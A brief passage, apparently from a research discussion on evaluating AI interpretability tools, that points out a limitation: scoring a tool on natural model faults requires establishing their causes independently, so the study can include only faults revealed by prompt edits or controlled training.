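The study would still leave out the faults on which an interpretability tool would be most valuable. To score a tool on a natural fault, the researchers must first establish its cause in some other way, so they can include only faults whose causes prompt edits or controlled training can reveal.
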